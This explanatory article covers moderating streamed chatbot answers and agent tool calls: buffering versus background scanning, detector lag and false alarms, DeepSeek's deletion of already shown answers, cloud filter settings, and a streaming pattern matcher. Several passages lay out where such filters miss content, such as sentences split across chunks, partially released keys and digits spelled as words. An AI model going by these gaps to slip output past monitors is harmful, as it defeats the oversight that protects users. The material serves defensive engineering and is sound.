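# Moderating streamed AI output and agent actions that cannot be taken back

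## Why a filter that reads the whole answer comes too late

An output filter is a program that checks what an AI system produces and can block it. Companies that run chatbots use one because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some users find wordings that get past the refusals, and ordinary questions occasionally draw dangerous answers. The usual filter judges finished text, which suits current AI products badly. Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, and agents, which are models connected to other programs, delete files, send messages and change records in the middle of a task. By the time the filter has the full output to check, some of it has already reached a reader or changed a database.

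### From token to screen

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes the user's prompt and all the tokens written so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and picks one. It repeats this until the answer ends. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, write this as a chain in which each token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. The part of the answer written so far is called the prefix. The rest does not exist yet, so a filter can only predict it.

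OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* says that, by default, the service generates the entire output before sending it. With streaming switched on, the service sends text as it generates it. Each piece is small, such as the fragment "ello frien" in an example from Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, and the receiving program appends it to the text it already has. The answer takes just as long to complete, but the user starts reading sooner. Engineers track that gain with the time to first token, which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time from sending the prompt to the generation of the first token. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to monitor it separately from total duration, because a first token within a second makes an agent feel fast to the user even when the whole job takes several seconds. A filter that holds text back doesn't change when the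 model generates its first token, but it delays when the user sees it.

A filter on the prompt runs before the model has written anything, so it cannot detect harm that appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. A filter that runs after generation can check the complete text, but Li and colleagues point out that showing the text immediately lets harmful output reach users before the filter has judged it, while holding the text back makes every user wait.

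A filter that runs during generation avoids that problem only by judging prefixes. Developers have often used classifiers trained on complete texts to judge unfinished ones. Li and colleagues argue that such classifiers stop harmful answers late, because they are more accurate when they have more of the response, and that re-encoding the whole prefix at each step wastes computation. OpenAI warns that partial completions may be harder to evaluate. The moderation scores it can return with an answer arrive only once the full output is available. The company tells developers to review those scores before they show the output or act on it, which in practice means buffering the whole answer.

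### What the user waits for, or sees

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer. Buffering the whole answer means holding it back until a check on it has finished, which delays the first word by those 20 seconds plus the duration of the check. Few products could accept that delay for every user. OpenAI reserves it for users it suspects of breaking its policies. According to its *Safety checks* guide, the company may delay their streams while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins if the checks pass, and no tokens appear if they fail. The guide recommends showing a loading spinner during the wait.

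Buffering the answer in pieces shortens the wait. With pieces of 50 tokens and a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the first words appear after one second plus the time for the check. The delay after that depends on whether the model keeps writing during each check. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated both arrangements on answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a check that took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Letting the model write the next chunk during the check added only 36, as long as a chunk took longer to write than to check, which held at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fell slightly behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, then, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the first piece, provided the model keeps writing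 during checks. But a check on the third piece can't take the fourth into account, and if the fourth reveals the purpose of the earlier text, that text is already on the screen.

Background scanning releases text immediately and checks it afterwards. This doesn't delay the first word, but if the verdict lags two seconds behind the text, about 100 tokens go out before the service can stop the answer. The service may then also retract text by removing or replacing what is already on the user's screen, but the user may have already read it, or a program may have saved it.

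How much those 100 tokens matter depends on where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues define the harm onset as the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe. In tokens, the onset is the first token at which the answer breaks the policy. If an answer opens with a refusal but then supplies the procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins. Exposure is the amount of violating text sent before the answer stops. If the harm begins at token 301 and the stream stops after token 400, the exposure is 100 tokens.

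Detectors that score every token can have a lag much shorter than two seconds. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three of them on 813 unsafe responses, with false-alarm rates limited to 5% and 1%. The median alarm came between 5 and 17 tokens after the harm began, or 0.1 to 0.34 seconds at the speed assumed here. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can tolerate no leak on the most severe topics to hold back a short buffer. A buffer of 20 tokens, which delays the text by 0.4 seconds, would have kept the violating text off the screen in at least half of the cases that the detectors caught. The quickest detector found 83.6% of the unsafe responses at the 5% limit, and the rest would have passed through a buffer of any length. The onset labels are also coarser than the measured delays. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, points out that its annotations mark the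 sentence in which the harm starts but not the exact token.

### Why frequent checks breed false alarms

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that it lets through. HaloGuard 2.0, a small open model that scores each token of an answer, blocked 14.3% of the safe responses and missed 19.5% of the unsafe ones in a pool of 12,347. Streaming adds errors of timing. Lenin and colleagues describe stopping an answer that would have remained safe, and stopping one only after its unsafe content is out. Their example of an ambiguous opening is "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping there would cut off the overview for a chemistry student, but by the time it is clear which answer is coming, the procedure may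 already be on the screen.

Running a large second model at every token would take a lot of computation. A linear probe needs much less because it uses the activations of the model that is writing, which are numbers that model computes internally for each token. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe whose score at each token is, apart from a normalising step, σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are weights and an offset learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1. The model computes h anyway, so the simplest probes need no extra pass through the network.

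Checks that take little compute can be run often, but their errors accumulate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, and a single flag stops the answer. If errors at different tokens are independent, the probability of wrongly stopping a harmless answer of T tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the detector would stop about 9.5% of harmless answers. Reducing that to 1% would require p to be about 0.00001.

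In practice, a detector's scores on neighbouring prefixes are correlated because the prefixes share almost all their text. A detector that is wrong at token 200 is likely to be wrong at token 201 too, so the errors bunch up in a few answers. For a given p, this bunching lowers the share of harmless answers that trigger an alarm, in the extreme case to p itself. The bunching can be strong. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, compared with about 0.3% if errors were independent in a 1,000-token answer. The answer had hardly begun by then, so the scores were following the prompt. Lenin and colleagues trace this to their first training corpus, in which nearly 98% of the unsafe examples were harmful from the first token, so the detector could usually classify them from the prompt alone.

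For these reasons, a per-token error rate is of little use to an operator, who needs the rate per answer. De Negri and colleagues choose the largest share of healthy responses that may raise any alarm, say 5%, and set the threshold at the lowest value that stays within that limit. Yu and colleagues also count per answer, treating a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags it at any prefix. Operators can also require more than one flag. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or when two in a row score at least 0.70. A rule that required a long run of high scores would ignore isolated spikes, but it would miss any harmful answer shorter than the run.

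Measures designed for finished texts can hide whether a detector fires early or late. De Negri and colleagues studied models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, a failure whose start is fairly easy to locate. On one model, three probes had nearly equal AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate bad responses from good ones. Yet one probe flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as either of the others. A rule that flagged only the last token of any response that had hit the length limit also scored almost perfectly, even though it always fires too late to stop anything.

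### Agents: a stream of actions

An agent's model acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the command to run or the file to overwrite. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Usually, the application around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then generates its next output from the updated conversation, and the loop repeats until an output contains no tool call.

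A single tool call is easier to check than a paragraph. Its arguments arrive in fragments, but an incomplete command has no effect. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* instructs developers to join the fragments and parse the result once the block closes. At that point the request is complete but has not taken effect, so this is the natural place for a gate, a check that a call must pass before the application carries it out. However, the same guide lets developers start a downstream request early, on partial arguments. And when a tool such as web search runs on Anthropic's servers, it has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the record of it.

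A series of calls cannot be checked as a whole before any of it runs, because later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. In a sample session from Anthropic, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one file and runs the tests again. A larger job can chain dozens of calls. A gate at step three can check only the actions so far, because the results that will determine step ten do not exist yet. It has the same handicap as a filter on half an answer. Reading a customer list and sending an email are both normal office work, but one after the other they may amount to a leak.

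Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested how much a session's history helps a gate decide which agent actions to pause for approval. They replayed recorded agent runs, some of which contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and they could tie it to a particular action. A gate that checked only whether a call reads or writes would have paused that action in 18 of them. A gate that also treated outgoing calls as risky once the session had read data would have paused it in all 29, with nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All eleven extra catches depended on treating a web page visit as a possible way to send data out, so the result supports that precaution more than the use of session history in general.

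How much harm a late check allows depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) takes its definitions from database theory, where they date to 1987 work on long transactions. An action is reversible if a second action can restore exactly the state that existed before it. Clearing a draft text field, an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026), is reversible. An action is compensable if no second action can restore that state exactly but one can bring about an acceptable state. For example, a refund offsets a mistaken charge, though both entries stay on the statement and the customer may have needed the money in the meantime. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or only at a prohibitive cost, as when an agent deletes the only copy of an account archive.

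Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact reversal: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The last condition rules out every disclosure. A backup can restore a deleted file, but the recipient of a confidential email will still know what it said. Similarly, once a reader has seen a harmful passage from a chatbot, its release is irreversible, and retraction can at best limit how many others see it.

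Agent tools that can take such actions are not rare. In a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers, Waghmare and Sufi put 333 in the lowest class, for calls that only read, and 115 in the most severe class, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. One of the two rated 148 tools from a sample, with AI assistance, and chose a more severe class than the registry's for 67 of them and a milder one for six.

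## DeepSeek: deleting an answer after the user has seen it

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. Many of its new users soon saw it delete answers it had already begun to show. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reports that when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, it wrote paragraphs on human rights violations before replacing them with the same message.

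Other users reported similar deletions. A Guardian reader in Mexico asked DeepSeek whether China legally recognises freedom of speech. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, which even threatened ChatGPT, responds to 'Tiananmen and criticism within China'* (2025), the app wrote about the suppression of protests in Hong Kong and re-education camps in Xinjiang, then removed all of it and offered to talk about maths, coding or logic. The German broadcaster DW received an answer on Taiwan's status that vanished within seconds. In Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The app named several scientists, but the entire text disappeared as it began to write "Liu", for Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Peace Prize in 2010.

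The hosted service still did this in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November, in which the testers asked in Spanish whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app shows the model's reasoning as it works. The testers saved a copy after the model had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them. When they looked again, the stock refusal had replaced everything. The deleted text was reasoning and notes on sources, so a service that displays a model's reasoning has to check that as well as the answer. The test covered only one night, and text disappeared only twice while the testers put six questions to nine models in two languages. But Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Querying DeepSeek in English and Chinese*, had noticed in September that the site sometimes answered a sensitive question and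 erased the answer a few seconds later.

### Where the deletion comes from

A language model only adds tokens, so some other part of the service must delete the answer. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords*, based on tests from November 2025, suggests that one system drafts the reply and a second reads it and decides whether to release it. Cowhig guesses that a separate censoring AI sits between the model and the user. Both rightly present this as inference, because the behaviour would also fit a model that emits a hidden signal that makes the app clear the page.

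The network traffic is better evidence. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 politically sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese information controls. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked five Chinese chatbots each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times in each language. A program typed the questions into each website as a person would. The researchers recorded and decrypted the data passing between the server and the browser, so they could compare what the server sent with what the page finally showed.

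When DeepSeek retracts an answer, the text arrives as usual until the server sends "content_filter" as the finish reason instead of the normal "stop", and the page then replaces the text with a refusal. DeepSeek blocked 230 of 1,200 attempts, and 62.2% of those blocks came at this output stage. The others came earlier, either as soon as the user sent the question or after a web search. The cut-off answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, although their length varied more, so the browser had often received most of the answer before the filter acted.

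So the server's response gives a content filter as the reason for the stop, and the stop comes after the text has been sent. This means the system scans the answer in the background and then retracts it. Much else about the design remains inference. The traffic does not show whether the filter is a list of words, a trained classifier or both, or how much text it reads at a time. The vanishing list of laureates looks like a match on a name, but Gazzetta concluded that the filter reacts to meaning regardless of wording. If the filter lags behind the display, its trigger is also hard to identify, because the last letters on the screen may have appeared after the words that set it off. Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about its moderation policies and got no answer.

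### Repeated attempts, languages and downloaded copies

If DeepSeek's input filter blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Output filters were less consistent. Across the five services, Ablove and colleagues counted 349 queries that triggered an output block at least once, and only 29 of them did so every time. This is probably because the model writes a different answer on each attempt and the filter reacts to what that answer contains. "Who is the leader of China?" was among the questions that DeepSeek blocked most reliably at the output stage, since a correct answer will normally include the name Xi Jinping. For most of the other questions, a user who asked again had some chance of keeping the answer.

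This variation makes the reports about language hard to interpret. Asia Business Daily reported that in January 2025 the South Korean news agency Yonhap saw deletions when it asked in English but no significant censorship in Korean. DW asked the chatbot four more questions about Taiwan, and it ignored three of them in Chinese but gave fuller replies in English. Reporters Without Borders tried more than 100 prompts and got almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

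The larger measurement suggests that language affects which questions DeepSeek blocks more than how many. Ablove and colleagues found that the service blocked 28 of the 80 questions at least once in English and 30 in each Chinese script. The questions it rejected before answering were the same in both Chinese scripts but largely different in English. A newsroom that tries four questions once in each language could therefore find a wide gap or none, partly by chance. The user's location seems to matter less. When the researchers ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, they saw no difference in how the services implemented their blocks.

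DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough hardware can run them without the company's website. Meyer tried a small version on a laptop. It answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but refused to discuss whether Xi had done anything bad. This is weak evidence about R1, DeepSeek's main model at the time, because the small versions are Qwen and Llama models to which DeepSeek had transferred some of R1's knowledge.

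A downloaded copy can still censor its answers, even though no website is there to delete them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship within R1, also tested DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor. V3 refused 0.48% of them and gave template-like answers, favourable to China and beside the point, to another 12.92%. R1's rate was significantly higher. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes such behaviour, which training builds into the weights, from rules that an external filter enforces. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart in a closed model. Users of DeepSeek's website have a similar problem, because an immediate refusal may come from the model or from the filter on the question, and no warning on the page shows which. An ordinary user can see that something other than the model has intervened only when an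 answer is deleted.

### How other services withdraw text

The other four chatbots in the study by Ablove and colleagues also moderated answers after starting to send them. Alibaba's Qwen removed the text and displayed a content security warning, though in some cases it only flashed a warning and left the answer in place. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, replaced the text with an error message, usually after sending a smaller part of the answer than DeepSeek or Qwen did. When Kimi blocked a query after a web search, its server also sent an instruction to remove the search results. ByteDance's Doubao wrote most of an answer, then broke off and said that it could not answer. This refusal looked like ordinary output, though a pop-up suggested changing the subject.

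Baidu-Chat went furthest in separating what it sent from what it showed. Its server sent the full answer to the browser, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes only a word or two. In all these products, the company runs both the filter and the page, so it can make the page hide or remove text the filter flags. Some cloud filters only report a violation and leave any retraction to the developer's application.

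A service has fewer ways to withdraw a spoken answer than a written one. A voice assistant can stop talking and delete the transcript, but it cannot remove audio it has already played.

### What retraction achieves and what it misses

The subjects that DeepSeek removes follow from Chinese law. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that may harm national security. Objections to those rules would be just as strong if DeepSeek buffered every answer and users never saw the forbidden text. The filter's delay is a separate problem, because the same delay would expose just as much of a nerve agent recipe, which nearly everyone would want removed. Outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate from the block counts because they do not know the exact policy. For example, deleting a plain statement of who leads China might be an error,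 or it might be what the company intended.

Retraction removes the answer from the page, so a slow reader does not finish it and someone who opens the conversation later does not find it. It may also keep the answer out of the model's later context, but if the server keeps the retracted text in the conversation, the model can draw on it when the user asks a follow-up question. Ablove and colleagues opened a new chat for every question, so their results do not show which of these DeepSeek does. They did find hints that other companies take precautions. Qwen let users continue in the same chat after only a warning, which implies that a block forced them to start a new one. Baidu-Chat's server messages contain a field called "needClearHistory", which was set whenever the service blocked a query before searching.

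Users can save an answer before DeepSeek deletes it, and doing so takes no special skill. The testers at AIthropology Lab had saved their copy within seconds of asking. Tangermann reports in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre* that a Reddit user made a screen recording of DeepSeek describing the "Tank Man" photograph from the Tiananmen protests and then erasing the description. Sources can leak too. When DeepSeek blocked a query after a web search, the browser had already received the links, and the service returned an average of 18 links per query.

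A program that reads the stream directly may have forwarded the text or acted on it before the filter finishes checking it, and removing the text from the web page doesn't undo that. A program that reads the page only after it stops changing misses the deleted text. The scraper that Ablove and colleagues built recorded only the error message that replaced the briefly visible text, which is one reason they also captured the network traffic. A company that audited its filter from finished pages would miss the deleted text too, and would count no exposure.

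For a service that streams its answers, late removal is still better than none, because it cuts the answer short and limits how much people see. It works much better for content that harms people who didn't want to see it than for content that helps someone determined to get it. A teenager who stumbles on a graphic passage about self-harm may well be better off if it disappears after two seconds, but someone looking for a synthesis route loses very little, because they can record the screen and try again.

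The argument against deleting an answer the user has already seen is that it draws attention to the removed text. The user learns that the operator wanted something gone and, having read part of the answer, has a good idea of what. DeepSeek's deletions became news in January 2025 partly because people could watch them happen and share recordings. A refusal from the outset would have given them much less to share. This attention harms the operator, but the press coverage is better evidence that deletions attract reporters than that ordinary users go looking for the missing text.

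The same visibility can help the user. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. Four answers cited the official announcement and reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth denied the dismissal and called the change a normal rotation of officials. Nothing on the page marked that answer as different from the others, so a user who asked only once could have taken it for a full account.

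## Cloud filters: holding text back or scanning it after release

Unlike DeepSeek, many companies that offer a chatbot run their own page but rent the model from a cloud provider, whose filter checks the text on its way to the company's application. The provider can stop the stream, but only the application can remove text already on the screen.

Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, have built-in filters. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers place between a model and its users. Alibaba Cloud sells text moderation as a separate service, which an application can call while the model is writing.

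### Check first or release first

By default, Azure buffers the answer in pieces and releases each piece only if it passes the filters, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that Bedrock also holds text until a scan finishes by default. Both companies also offer background scanning, which they call "asynchronous". In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed Azure's version as a preview for approved customers, but any customer can now switch it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

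NeMo Guardrails has the opposite default. Once a developer turns on streaming for output checks, the toolkit releases each piece in full before checking it, unless the developer changes the "stream_first" setting. NVIDIA's documents differ on when this happens. According to *Stream Smarter and Safer*, tokens reach the user as the model writes them, whereas the diagram in *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* shows them being released only when the piece is full.

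With Alibaba's service, the developer's application sends in fragments of the answer and gets back risk labels (Alibaba Cloud, *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*). The application can choose to hold the text or show it while waiting for the labels.

### How much text each check covers

NeMo Guardrails checks 200 tokens at a time by default and re-reads the last 50 tokens of the previous piece. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, but only tokens 201 to 400 are new text for the user. NVIDIA suggests pieces of 50 tokens with 20 re-read for low latency, and pieces of 300 with 75 re-read for maximum safety. Its engineers warn that small pieces, such as 128 tokens, can miss violations that span more than one piece.

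Bedrock runs a check every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. That is about nine English words. AWS's guide to the two modes gives no figure for how much earlier text each check includes. If a check covered only the 50 new characters, Bedrock would check most sentences in fragments.

Microsoft does not give the size of Azure's buffer either, but a sample from its background mode suggests that the filters scan the same text more than once. In an answer to "What is color?", one verdict covers characters 44 to 198 and a later one covers characters 44 to 571.

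Alibaba's service joins the fragments itself. The application labels every fragment of an answer with the same session ID, and the service checks each new fragment together with the earlier ones. A fragment can have up to 600 characters. Alibaba Cloud gives the limit for the joined text as 5,000 characters in one place and 2,000 in another, so the lower figure is safer to plan for. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* also describes a sliding window, in which the application sends the most recent N characters after every X new ones. If X is 100 and N is 500, each check repeats 400 characters from the previous one.

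### How late the warning comes

In background mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. At four characters a token and 50 tokens a second, that is about five seconds of writing. In one of Microsoft's samples, the request is for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives the song token by token. A message then rates characters 65 to 1,056 as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message reports protected material in the same characters and ends the stream. By then, up to 991 characters of the answer may have been on the screen.

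Developers can easily misread these messages. A "safe" rating covers only the categories it names. A separate number, "check_offset", shows how far moderation is complete, and it stayed at 65 in both messages. In the answer about colour, the last verdict came after the message that marks the answer as finished, so an application that stopped reading there would have missed it. The positions are also approximate, so an application may have to remove a long passage to be sure of removing one bad line.

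AWS promises to block later chunks once its filter finds something, but sets no limit on how long that may take. With NeMo Guardrails, the wait is at most the time it takes to generate the rest of the piece and check it. At the default size and 50 tokens a second, that is four seconds plus the check. The toolkit then ends the stream with an error message, and NVIDIA leaves the calling application to deal with text already sent. Alibaba's delay depends on how often the application sends text. The company sells a faster version for developers who want each check to take less than 100 milliseconds.

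Some functions do not work in background mode. Masking replaces personal data with a placeholder, so it has to happen before the user sees the text. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024), a model lists three chief executives and the filter replaces each name with "{NAME}". Bedrock does not support masking in background mode. NVIDIA's guide includes a configuration that checks for personal data with the release-first setting. That check could stop the answer after a phone number leaked, but it could not hide the number. On Azure, the background option supports every filter, but Microsoft's copyright protection for customers may not cover material that the filter flags late.

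Holding text back doesn't guarantee that it will be checked. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Developers can detect this only by looking for an error message in the results. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks can't work on a stream at all because they need the complete response, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. These checks translate an answer into formal logic and compare it with a company's rules.

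| | Azure | Bedrock | NeMo Guardrails | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text per check | Buffer, size not given | 50 characters by default | 200 tokens by default | Up to 600 new characters |
| Earlier text re-read | No figure given | No figure given | 50 tokens by default | Joined text up to 2,000 or 5,000 characters |
| Default order | Check first | Check first | Release first | Application decides |
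| Latest warning after release | About 1,000 characters | No limit given | End of the piece plus the check | Depends on the application |
| Limits after release | Copyright protection may lapse | No masking | Cannot hide sent text | Returns labels, not masked text |
| Who removes shown text | Application | Application | Application | Application |

### A sentence that straddles two pieces

Suppose a chatbot writes this to a man who is stalking a former partner: "Your ex finishes work at nine and walks home alone, so wait by the canal bridge, where there are no cameras." If each word and punctuation mark is one token and the sentence starts at token 190, it ends at token 213. If the service cuts the answer after token 200, the first piece ends at "alone," and the second begins at "so wait".

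A buffered service checks every token before release, but if it checks each piece separately, it could find nothing wrong and release the whole sentence. The first half describes someone's routine, and the second could be advice to a photographer. The sample program in AWS's 2024 guide checks text this way, in batches of about 1,000 characters with no overlap, although the guide advises developers to carry over context and avoid splitting sentences.

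With NVIDIA's 50-token overlap, the second check covers the whole sentence. If the classifier flags the threat, the service withholds tokens 201 to 400, and the man sees only that his ex finishes work at nine and walks home alone. He probably knew that already, but in another answer the half already released could be the dangerous one.

Background scanning with the same overlap finds the same threat, but too late to keep it off the screen. At 50 tokens a second, the sentence is complete after 4.3 seconds, but the second check can't start until token 400 has been generated, at 8 seconds. By then, the full sentence has been on the screen for 3.7 seconds, and at least 187 more tokens have followed it.

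The overlap helps only when it includes the earlier text needed to judge the new text. If the woman's routine had come at token 100 and the advice about the bridge at token 250, the second check would again have covered only the advice. Alibaba's joined text goes back further, at least 2,000 characters or roughly 500 tokens of English. Cutting at the ends of sentences, as SentGuard does, would have kept this sentence whole, but it would still split a plan that takes up several paragraphs.

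### What frequent checks cost

Checking text in shorter pieces requires more checks. In an AWS example, a coding assistant writes a 5,000-character function, and Bedrock runs 100 checks on it at the default interval. AWS measures use in units of 1,000 characters and counts a shorter text as a full unit, so with three kinds of safeguard switched on, the function uses 300 units. For code, AWS recommends raising the interval to 1,000 characters, which reduces the total to five checks and 15 units. In the default mode, however, users would then wait about five seconds for the first text at 50 tokens a second.

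Alibaba Cloud gives the example of an application that generates 10,000 tokens a second. The model costs about 207,000 yuan a month, and checking every 200 tokens adds 97,200 yuan at the standard rate. The moderation service designed for language models costs twice as much per call, so the checks would cost 194,400 yuan, almost as much as the model. A prepaid plan with 1,000 checks a second costs 33,300 yuan. Alibaba Cloud says this plan allows a check every three to five tokens, but at 10,000 tokens a second it allows one every ten.

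For code, AWS prefers to skip most checks during writing and scan the finished file before the assistant saves it. This makes sense for dangerous code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but less sense for a leaked password, which anyone watching the screen can read as the model writes it. AWS's sample program also divides the finished file into separate blocks of 1,000 characters, so a password that crosses a boundary is split between two blocks, even though the program had the whole file.

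### Matching fixed patterns exactly

Passwords, access keys and account numbers often have a fixed format, so a program can search for them without judging what the text means. The difficulty is getting the same result however the stream splits the text. Frost (2026) proves in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a program can do this without rescanning earlier text.

Each rule in Frost's system has two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule once it contains both. A rule for a single key format can use the same pattern twice. The simplest correct method is to add each new piece to everything before it, search the whole text, and release the piece only if the text breaks no rule. Otherwise, the service withholds the piece and ends the stream. This works however the text is divided, but it searches the same text many times. An answer of 16,384 characters in pieces of 64 needs 256 searches,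 which together cover about 2.1 million characters.

Frost's matcher processes each character once. For each pattern, it stores how much of the pattern the text may have matched so far, the last character, and whether a definite match has already occurred. If a piece of text ends after "key-48", the matcher continues from that point when the next piece arrives.

Patterns that depend on word boundaries need extra care because later text can undo a match. In one of Frost's examples, a rule forbids the whole words "color" and "shape" from both appearing. The first piece is "color", which counts as a match because the text ends there. The second piece begins with "s", which turns the word into "colors" and undoes the match. A matcher that had recorded the match permanently could later block a harmless answer. The third piece is "color" followed by a space, which makes the match definite. The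 fourth piece, "shape", completes the rule, so the matcher withholds it. The next letter might have turned the word into "shapes", but the matcher decides using only the text so far.

The theorem is that this matcher and the full search make the same decision about the text so far after each piece, up to and including the first decision to block. This holds for any list of rules in the permitted pattern language, any finite text and any division into pieces. The proof goes character by character. If the stored state corresponds to a full search of the text so far, it still does after one more character, so the methods agree at the end of every piece.

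The result holds only for a limited pattern language, which allows alternatives, repetition and word boundaries. It excludes backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one, and recognises only unaccented Latin letters, ordinary digits and other basic characters. The result also requires that every stream has its own stored state, that the rules stay the same while an answer is being written, and that each piece passes through the matcher before release.

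A fixed overlap cannot replace the stored state for every pattern. It is enough for a key of known length if the overlap is at most one character shorter than the key. But a pattern may consist of an opening word, any number of characters on the same line, and a closing word. If the line is long enough, the opening word will no longer be in the overlap when the closing word arrives.

Frost tested Python and TypeScript versions of the matcher on 101,653 combinations of a text and a way of dividing it into pieces, using the private rules of Bee, a product of his company HEOSSI. He tested another 100,345 combinations with a public set of rules. Both versions always gave the same result as the full search. Frost also timed the Python version on harmless text of 16,384 characters. With pieces of 64 characters, the matcher took 30.2 milliseconds for the whole answer, or about 0.12 milliseconds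 per piece, while repeated searches with Python's built-in pattern engine took 96.6 milliseconds. With pieces of eight characters, the matcher took 37.8 milliseconds and the repeated searches took 769.5. With pieces of 512 characters, the repeated searches were faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4 for the matcher, because the built-in engine is fast and only had to run 32 times. All of these delays are tiny compared with the minute or more that a model would take to write such an answer.

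### A key in three pieces

A secret that consists of "key-" and six digits can be split across a streamed answer that arrives as "Use key-4", "821" and "07 to log in". How much of the secret reaches the user depends on what the service withholds.

| Piece | Each piece searched separately | Completing piece withheld | Every possible beginning withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use key-4" | Release | Release | Release "Use", hold "key-4" |
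| "821" | Release | Release | Hold |
| "07 to log in" | Release | Withhold and stop | Discard held text and stop |
| Shown to the user | The whole key | "Use key-4821" | "Use" |

Frost's method corresponds to the middle option. Frost guarantees only that the service withholds the piece that completes a rule. This keeps the complete key off the screen, but the user has four of the six digits and only 100 combinations left to try. The protection can be even weaker for a payment card number, because its last digit is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the others. If the final piece contains only that digit, the user can still work out the full number.

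The service can close this gap by holding back any text that could be the start of a match. For a ten-character pattern, such as this key, it can always hold back the latest nine characters, which delays the text by two or three tokens, or about 0.05 seconds. Patterns without a maximum length cause much longer delays. In the rule about "color" and "shape", the second word could come at any time after the first, so the service would have to hold everything from "color" onwards until the answer ended.

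Neither version catches a key if the model writes its digits as words, puts spaces between them, or uses lookalike characters from another alphabet. Both also miss a forbidden procedure described in words that no pattern contains. Because patterns don't account for context, the filter can't distinguish a working key from a made-up one in a programming tutorial, so it blocks both.

A service that scans for meaning in the background can also run a matcher before release, since a delay of 0.12 milliseconds per piece is too short to notice. The matcher would stop the ten-character key before it was complete, but the advice about the canal bridge would still reach the screen.

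## Constitutional Classifiers: stopping an answer at the token where risk is detected

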